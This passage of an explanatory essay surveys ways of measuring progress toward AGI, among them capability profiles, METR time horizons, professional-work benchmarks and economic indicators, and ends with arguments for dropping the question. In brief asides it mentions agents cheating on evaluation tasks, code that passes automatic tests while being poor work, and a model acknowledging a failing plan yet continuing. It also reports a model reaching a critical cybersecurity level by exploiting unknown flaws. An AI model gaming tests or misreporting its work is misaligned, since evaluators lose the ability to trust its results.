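DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of any real system with human baselines by early December 2026. Its next public benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, uses 544 prompts to test reliability. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it checks whether models can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once. This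 should help with the problem of varying results, but it doesn't provide the profile's ten scores. A three-week contest offers $50,000 to people who find tasks that still defeat the best models, which is rather like the search for gaps that Legg proposed.

### Ten domains from a theory of human intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues had already published scores for real systems in October 2025. They based the structure of the scores on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

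CHC theory comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose people who are good at mentally rotating shapes are usually good at imagining folded paper too, but only slightly better than average at recalling lists of words. Factor analysis would group the first two tests together and put the third in a different group. More than a century of such studies has produced a hierarchy in which general intelligence divides into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and these divide into many narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this structure, explicitly or not. Some psychologists criticize the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite them without entering the dispute.

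Hendrycks and colleagues adapt CHC theory into ten domains worth 10 points each. They chose the equal weights, which aren't part of the theory, to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

General knowledge has five parts worth 2 points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. In science, a system earns both points if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology. A 5, the top mark, in an Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take for college credit, is enough to show proficiency in chemistry or biology. Physics requires a 5 in two exams. At most about a fifth of the people who take such an exam get a 5. A system that knew all three sciences would still get only 2 points, because the aim is to check for an educated person's knowledge rather than reward encyclopaedic learning.

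Mathematics is similarly divided into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. For algebra, a system gets 1 point for solving SAT-level problems and another for solving problems from school competitions. A system earns both points if it scores more than 90% on the algebra section of the public MATH dataset and passes checks for memorisation.

The tests of long-term memory storage are much simpler. An examiner might introduce the system to someone and ask for the person's name the next day, or ask it to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Most adults could do these things without preparation.

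### Where the 27% and 57% came from

The domain scores are more informative than the totals:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | What GPT-5 still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Some knowledge of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, and adapting to unstated rules |
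| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Memory for sounds and most memory for images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning and scanning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing speech sounds |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Quick reactions, and quick work with images |
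| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do. Another 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

The two totals are a poor basis for a straight-line forecast because 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked were in the three domains that had not improved. The line would reach 100% in early 2029, but scores in those domains might stay where they were for years, or one invention in long-term memory might add 10 points at once.

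The scores are out of date: in August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Brockman and Huang made their declarations in September, Astra had no published score under one of the most explicit definitions of AGI available. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that it would gain some of the points that GPT-5 lost for induction and adaptation, but that would add at most 3 points.

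Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can check by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and they expect graders to reach somewhat different totals. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated than a fixed dataset. But a company and its critics could publish different scores for the same model and both claim to have followed the paper. Burnell and colleagues also criticize earlier efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with people. Most of the pass marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme are meant to represent an adult's performance but were not set by testing adults.

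### A level for each ability, or a rating for each question

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, combined profiles with levels in its AI Capability Indicators, first published in 2025. The indicators rate AI on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from level 1 to level 5, and at level 5 AI would match the full range of human ability in that domain. The first edition placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

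This may be the most convenient design for a government. A minister can understand "level 3 in language, level 2 in social interaction" without knowing statistics, and officials can compare the levels with what particular jobs require. The drawback, as with the driving levels, is that a lot of progress can happen within one level. The robotic scales are also irrelevant to definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks, although readers can leave them out.

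*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which instead starts by rating what each question demands. The researchers wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, and had a language model use them to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it has an even chance of answering correctly.

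Suppose a question demands level 4 knowledge of chemistry but only level 1 reasoning. A system with level 2 chemistry knowledge and level 5 reasoning would probably get it wrong, even though its superb reasoning might make it look like a safe choice for a science question. Using the demand ratings, Zhou and colleagues could correctly predict about 88% of the time whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B would answer a question correctly.

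This is an advantage over the other profiles, none of which has a comparable record of prediction. The ratings also show which abilities existing benchmarks require. One benchmark, meant to test logical reasoning with questions from civil service exams, also required specialist knowledge and metacognition. However, the predictions were only from results on some benchmark questions to results on others, and a model can also fail a question for a reason that none of the 18 scales describes.

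### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A short vocabulary test gives a fair indication of a person's verbal ability, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A language model could define every word in the test yet lack the other abilities that people with large vocabularies usually have. Although its score would be accurate, the usual conclusion about its verbal ability might be false. The main objection to building profiles from human tests is this problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

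One of the tasks in Hendrycks and colleagues' reading domain is to count the r's in "raspberry". An adult who couldn't do this would probably have trouble reading. GPT-4 got no marks for this kind of task, yet it earned two of the three points for reading comprehension. It did badly at counting letters because language models don't receive text as individual letters. As Burnell and colleagues explain, software first breaks the text into chunks, which loses some information about spelling. So a task that tests basic literacy in people largely tests how well a model handles those chunks.

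Reaction time has a similar problem. In people it partly reflects how quickly the brain works, but a model's reaction time also depends on the company's servers and how long the company has set the model to think.

In a more serious example from the contest entries, Claude Haiku wrote that its farm was a mistake and could not be ready in time, then carried on building it. People often persist with bad plans too, but someone who had just written that down would usually stop. GAUGE exists because a model can similarly be aware of its own uncertainty without behaving accordingly. A test that only asked models to identify their mistakes could therefore give a high metacognition score to a system that never acts on what it identifies.

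Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, so nobody should assume that its scores mean the same thing for a different kind of subject. They want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. The objection applies to CHC theory as well as to individual tests, because the theory's groups of abilities come from the ways in which people differ from one another. Researchers need separate data to determine whether AI systems differ along the same lines. Hendrycks and colleagues' own results hint at a problem. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at keeping track of long texts, but the improvement appeared under reading, while the score for working memory with text stayed the same.

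Tests designed for AI aren't automatically better, however. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Around half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, that they didn't clearly define, and only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Switching from human tests to AI benchmarks would mean giving up decades of research on the human tests and relying on benchmarks that have often been studied very little.

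### Has the system already seen the answers?

Contamination, in which test questions or close copies get into a system's training data, is a special case of the same problem. A student who has memorised the answers to a physics exam has shown good memory rather than knowledge of physics.

Contamination has already inflated some scores. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the questions came out, and in *MathArena* they report strong signs of contamination in an older competition, the 2024 edition of an American exam called AIME. The best models also did impressively on new and harder competitions, so contamination does not explain all of their ability. Concerned about this problem, Kaggle staff argue in Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, that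 evaluators should learn from competitions, which have long had to stop entrants from cheating.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose rewording the questions, or using similar ones, to see whether the score holds up. They say they usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for a point. However, in their appendix they accept a high enough mark as sufficient for most of the science and mathematics tests, subject to checks for memorisation and robustness. These points then depend on those checks, since the exams are well known and datasets such as MATH have been public for years.

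DeepMind's requirement to keep the tasks private is safer, but it is in tension with its public contest. The contest is a good way to collect ideas, but anyone can now play Turn Bench's games online, and developers could train a model on similar ones. Evaluators would have to create new private versions, and collect new human scores if the difficulty changed. An outside auditor would also need to see the private tasks, because otherwise people would have to place a lot of trust in a company that writes, keeps and scores its own secret test.

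### What remains of the profile

Defenders can answer the general objection better than they can answer the one about contamination. If strength in one ability may not carry over to another in machines, that is a reason to measure more abilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities one by one for this reason, rather than inferring, say, a system's memory from its vocabulary. Burnell and colleagues likewise call for several kinds of task within each faculty, and they expect to revise their list as AI systems turn out to have abilities that people lack, such as sensing with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

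This reply works well if the profile is meant to describe what a system can do, but less well if it is meant to diagnose why the system fails. A user needs to know that a system can't recall yesterday's conversation, whatever the cause. But GPT-4's low score for letters did not show that it was bad at reading, and a developer who trained it on more novels to fix the problem would have wasted money. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the designer of Turn Bench, acknowledges the same difficulty. It says that any score reflects both what a model can do and how well the prompt draws it out, and that it is odd to describe language models as having cognitive abilities at all.

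The most useful evidence would show whether a system's scores predict how well it does real work. Researchers have spent decades checking how human test scores relate to success at work, but there is little comparable research for AI. It seems reasonable that a system with a low planning score would struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues admit that someone still has to demonstrate such links. Until then, the hospital in the opening example could use a memory score to rule out a clearly unsuitable system, but it would be unwise to choose a system based on its profile. Burnell and colleagues agree that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work.

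## The case for measuring the work AI can do

If buyers have to test a system on the actual work anyway, evaluators could measure that work instead of mental faculties. An employer needs to know whether a bookkeeping system balances the books, not whether it has a good memory. A system that remembers nothing and has to reread the whole ledger every day could still replace a bookkeeper. AI's effects on society through jobs, prices and discoveries likewise depend on what systems get done.

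This approach also avoids much of the trouble with construct validity, because a job that a client would pay for is a direct sample of what people want to know about, while a memory test is only a proxy. The results also come in units that planners can use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that anyone expecting slow progress should reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or once more than half of AI research is substantially automated, neither of which requires a judgment about whether AGI has arrived.

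### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues there proposed the time horizon, which describes an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

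1. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two experts need one hour and four hours, the result is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to the agent's success at tasks of different lengths.
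4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Take an invented agent with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
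|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours but an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so anyone quoting a time horizon has to give the success rate.

A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model may do much better on some of those tasks than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

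### From thirty seconds to more than twelve hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the 50% horizons of five models:

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 could complete some of METR's hardest. In the spring of 2026, METR measured the next leader, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at around 16 hours, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

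METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a fair description of the whole field. People have also made estimates for the newest models by extrapolating from other benchmarks. Naam cites one by Benjamin Todd of 30 to 40 hours.

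The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 was about 131 days, a little over four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

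Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The exponential trend partly reflects the use of task length as the scale, as well as improvement in the models.

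Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar because the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. He is right about the headline number, since few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation about reliability, the property employers care about most.

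METR acknowledges several limits to its measurements. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be much faster. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a person's job for a day.

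### Two samples of professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, samples paid work more broadly. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compare an AI's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first round, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on just under half of the tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 met that standard on 70.9% of tasks.

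The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on complete freelance projects. The Decoder reports that it has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The projects include 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

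The same model looked close to taking over professional work on one measure and nearly useless on the other. Most GDPval tasks supply the necessary context and end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models are good at producing. A freelance animator, by contrast, has to make the whole film and keep it in sync with the voiceover. Both results are accurate, but each covers only some kinds of professional work.

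Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports these automation rates:

| Model | Share of projects at professional quality |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

(The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, but 38 projects out of 240 would be 15.8%.) Better models account for only part of the rise, because the three newest also had a stronger harness, in which a separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. All of these results predate Astra.

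Grading this work is expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, whose projects people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.3%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and current agents are still weak at operating such programs. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track relative progress, but it can't measure how much work AI can do.

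The index's results also show a limit of METR's approach. Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which did not hold for these projects. AI could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Office and computer work

Agent benchmarks test whether a system can operate software and carry a job through many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores from September 2026:

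| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | – |

The OSWorld figure includes credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra did not necessarily complete 72.6% of them. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. The AutomationBench result is the most striking, because Astra more than doubled Sol's score there while scoring almost the same on the broad Intelligence Index. An evaluator interested in office work would have seen a large advance that the general index barely registered.

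Still, when Brockman said AGI might already be here, Astra was scoring under 50% on a benchmark of professional work and 99.9% on unfamiliar games. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in November, so these scores are probably no longer the best available.

### Why open-ended work lags

Developers can train a model on a programming task by running the code it writes millions of times and rewarding whatever passes the tests. They can't train it this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this difference helps account for the speed of progress in coding and mathematics. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that software can score, so their tests over-represent the tasks that are easiest to train on.

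Automatic scoring changes the work being measured. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the differences that METR's original paper lists between its tasks and real ones. The agents don't have to deal with other agents, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and their mistakes rarely have severe consequences. A program can also pass every automatic test even though no colleague would agree to maintain it. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

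METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are consistent if METR would not want to run every competent evaluation.

OpenAI's internal data suggests that checkability is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

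| Task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% |
| 2–4 hours of human work, October 2026 | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work, March 2026 | 13% |
| 4–8 hours of human work, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Code for running models is presumably easier to check than most research work, but agents did worst at it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, where quality is largely a matter of opinion. Familiarity with a large, unusual codebase may matter as much to agents' performance as a clear measure of success. People may also judge a summary more leniently than a program that has to run.

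The rise since March is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers will get more successes as they learn what agents are good at, but more failures if they delegate more ambitious tasks.

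Naam uses the company data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with several hours on METR's scale. He puts the gap between extrapolated benchmark horizons and real work at 41 times for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR pays, so the same work counts as shorter inside a company. Allowing for the full tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which seems a more reasonable estimate of how much clean tasks overstate the models' abilities, though the benchmark figures are extrapolated.

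### Reading progress from the economy

Economic data offer an alternative for anyone who considers all tests artificial. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 aggregate indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and as of May 2026 seven of them showed no evidence that it was. The Lab also found that employment trends across occupations were correlated with the use of AI to automate tasks but not with its use to assist people, a difference that a count of users alone would not show.

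Employment gives a similarly modest signal. S&P Global asked companies whether AI had raised or lowered their staff numbers over the past year, then subtracted the share reporting a fall from the share reporting a rise. The result was −5 points, whereas the previous survey had been neutral to slightly positive. Each company counts equally, however many jobs it added or cut, so the figure doesn't measure the net change in jobs.

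Revenue is the easiest indicator to obtain but perhaps the hardest to interpret. If an AI drafted a contract for $5 that a lawyer would have drafted for $500, its maker would record only $5 in revenue. If competition halved the price the following year, revenue from the same amount of work would also halve.

The share of a company's own research that AI does is more closely related to capability, and it matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could speed up everything else. The simplest way to measure this share is to count hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that agents still rarely did high-level planning. This measure counts a night an agent spends on a failed experiment the same as a night that leads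 to a discovery.

Asking where the ideas behind a model came from is more informative. According to Infobae, in September OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind Astra. In November, one of them credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with identifying key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

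Evaluators can also measure the output. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Even if METR is right about the cause, progress sped up by far less than that. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or they saved most of the time on tasks that had not been limiting the pace of research.

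### Ability without adoption

All the economic measures are affected by adoption, which depends on law, price and habit as well as ability. For this reason, Morris and colleagues judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment. Forecasters also treat ability and adoption as very different. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. Different wordings of one question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, far less than this 69-year gap.

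Price is the easiest of the three barriers to measure. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and the average project in its index is worth $600. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client who spent the full budget every time would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, and would also have to find it among the failures. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" for such comparisons, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains is the budget at which spending on an AI or on a person produces the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300, so above $3,300 it was still cheaper to pay a person.

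Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that new records for AI autonomy won't by themselves persuade companies to hand over their work. Companies may be acting out of habit, or their managers may have noticed failures that the benchmarks don't include, and it is hard to tell which. Low adoption a few months after a model's release is therefore weak evidence about its ability. If firms still declined to use a cheap, legal system several years later, that would be a good reason to doubt the tests it had passed.

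### What this shows about OpenAI's definition

Work measures fit the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter better than they fit any other, because that definition concerns "most economically valuable work". They can provide fairly direct evidence against a claim that a system meets it. A system that fails at 84% of ordinary freelance projects does not outperform humans at most work of that kind. The charter's standard is also higher than that of the index, which requires a system only to match humans.

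Showing that a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter is harder than showing that it doesn't. Freelance projects and office tasks are a small part of the economy, and the charter does not exclude physical work, so a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that a system can do nursing, building or farming. Evaluators would also have to weight each kind of work by its economic value, which AI changes. Once machines do a task cheaply, it earns less, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Measured at current prices, AI could take over one occupation after another and still not do "most economically valuable work". Statisticians who measure inflation deal with a similar problem by fixing a basket of goods, and a usable version of OpenAI's definition would need a fixed basket of jobs from a stated year.

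Under other definitions of AGI, these measures leave out much of what matters. They don't show how much practice a system needed, which is the focus of the ARC Prize definition, or whether it can do things people do without pay, such as following a friend's story. They are also a poor guide to danger. Astra reached the level OpenAI classes as critical in cybersecurity, partly because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and no index of freelance projects would have revealed that.

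## The case for dropping the question of arrival

All the measures so far, from making coffee to the time horizon, are meant to show how close AI is to AGI. Some people, including Sam Altman at times, think this is not worth finding out. When CNBC asked in August 2025 whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it differently (Newsio, 2025). In his view, the continuing exponential growth in what models can do was what mattered. Days before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, he reportedly described AGI as "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", although his colleague Greg Brockman then welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

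People who want to drop the question tend to run together three different claims:

- The concept of AGI is incoherent, so no system could be one.
- The concept is coherent but vague, so there is no exact point at which a system becomes an AGI.
- The concept is clear enough, but knowing that a system is an AGI would not help anyone decide what to do.

If the concept of AGI is incoherent, levels and profiles that lead up to it are as misguided as a single test. If the concept is only vague, a scale might fix that. If a verdict on whether AGI has arrived is useless for decisions, even a perfect test would be wasted effort.

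### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, defend the claim of incoherence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that most definitions of AGI treat people as the model of generality, although people are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but we call him good at chess only because the rest of us are so bad at it. A program that beats him easily isn't particularly difficult to write.

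A definition of AGI that covers every computable task is not feasible, because no single learning method is best for every problem and any real system has limited resources. One that covers only what people can do is not really general, so Goldfeder and colleagues call it inconsistent. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition on this ground, and their table of failed definitions lists the wording of OpenAI's charter twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess.

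Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest.

Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that people cannot do everything, but this does not make AGI incoherent. A general hospital does not treat every disease. Legg's definition does not require people to be able to do everything, and it would work just as well without the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that names matter, because a field that takes humans as its goal will aim too low. That is a reason to choose another goal, but it does not show a contradiction in this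 one. They propose instead an intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people are incapable, but "important" is hardly more precise than "general".

The psychologist Steven Pinker also calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He makes an exception for the statistical factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests, which he compares to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. This exception does little to support the concept of AGI, because AI's abilities often don't vary together as people's do.

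### Ten thousand small improvements

The argument from vagueness is more interesting. Suppose psychologists list 10,000 cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and a developer releases a series of models, each able to do one more task than the last.

1. A model that can do none of the tasks is not an AGI.
2. One more task, such as reading a bus timetable, never turns a model that is not an AGI into one that is.
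3. Therefore, the model that can do all 10,000 tasks is not an AGI.

The conclusion is false by Legg's definition, so the second premise must fail at some release, but nobody can say which one. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to show that adding grains of sand one at a time never produces a heap.

Heaps exist even though the boundary between a heap and a non-heap is vague. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar argument in a June 2026 reply, that a destination that is clear from afar can be real even if its borders are fuzzy up close. A walker can head for a mountain and later be sure of having reached it without knowing which step was the first one on it.

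The paradox does show that any exact threshold is partly a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at 100%, so a system that lacked a single point for musical judgment would not be an AGI. Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". *Do we already have AGI?*, by Todd, agrees that generality and performance are continuous. Todd still thinks the human level is a natural place for the line, because AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while AI that can do almost everything they do would be more like an addition to the workforce.

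The AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that many useful concepts, such as justice, are fuzzy. She argued in 2026 that AGI was a useful direction to point in while AI was far from it, but that today's systems are inside the "fuzzy cloud" of definitions, beyond some people's and well short of others'. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, it could meet them years apart. One person may now use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with tools, while another means a system that could run civilisation without people.

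Toner and Irving can both be right, since a real destination may stop being a useful signpost once people are close to it. But much of Toner's complaint, like Altman's, is about ambiguity rather than vagueness. People use one word for several concepts, which they can largely fix by saying whose definition they mean. Vagueness, the sorites problem, remains after they choose a definition. A scale handles it better than a single test because the whole verdict doesn't depend on one step.

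### A milestone that changes no decisions

Nobody needed a definition to tell whether the Manhattan Project had built a nuclear weapon. The explosion was obvious, and the weapon's use had immediate consequences. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately consequential. According to the essay, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for how businesses should plan, what safety measures developers need or how governments should react.

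They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world.** The definition in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which it shouldn't.
- **Internal workings.** Observers can't easily tell whether a system understands or plans as people do, and AI could transform society long before it did.
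- **Behaviour in tests.** Developers can build systems that beat a benchmark without being useful outside it.

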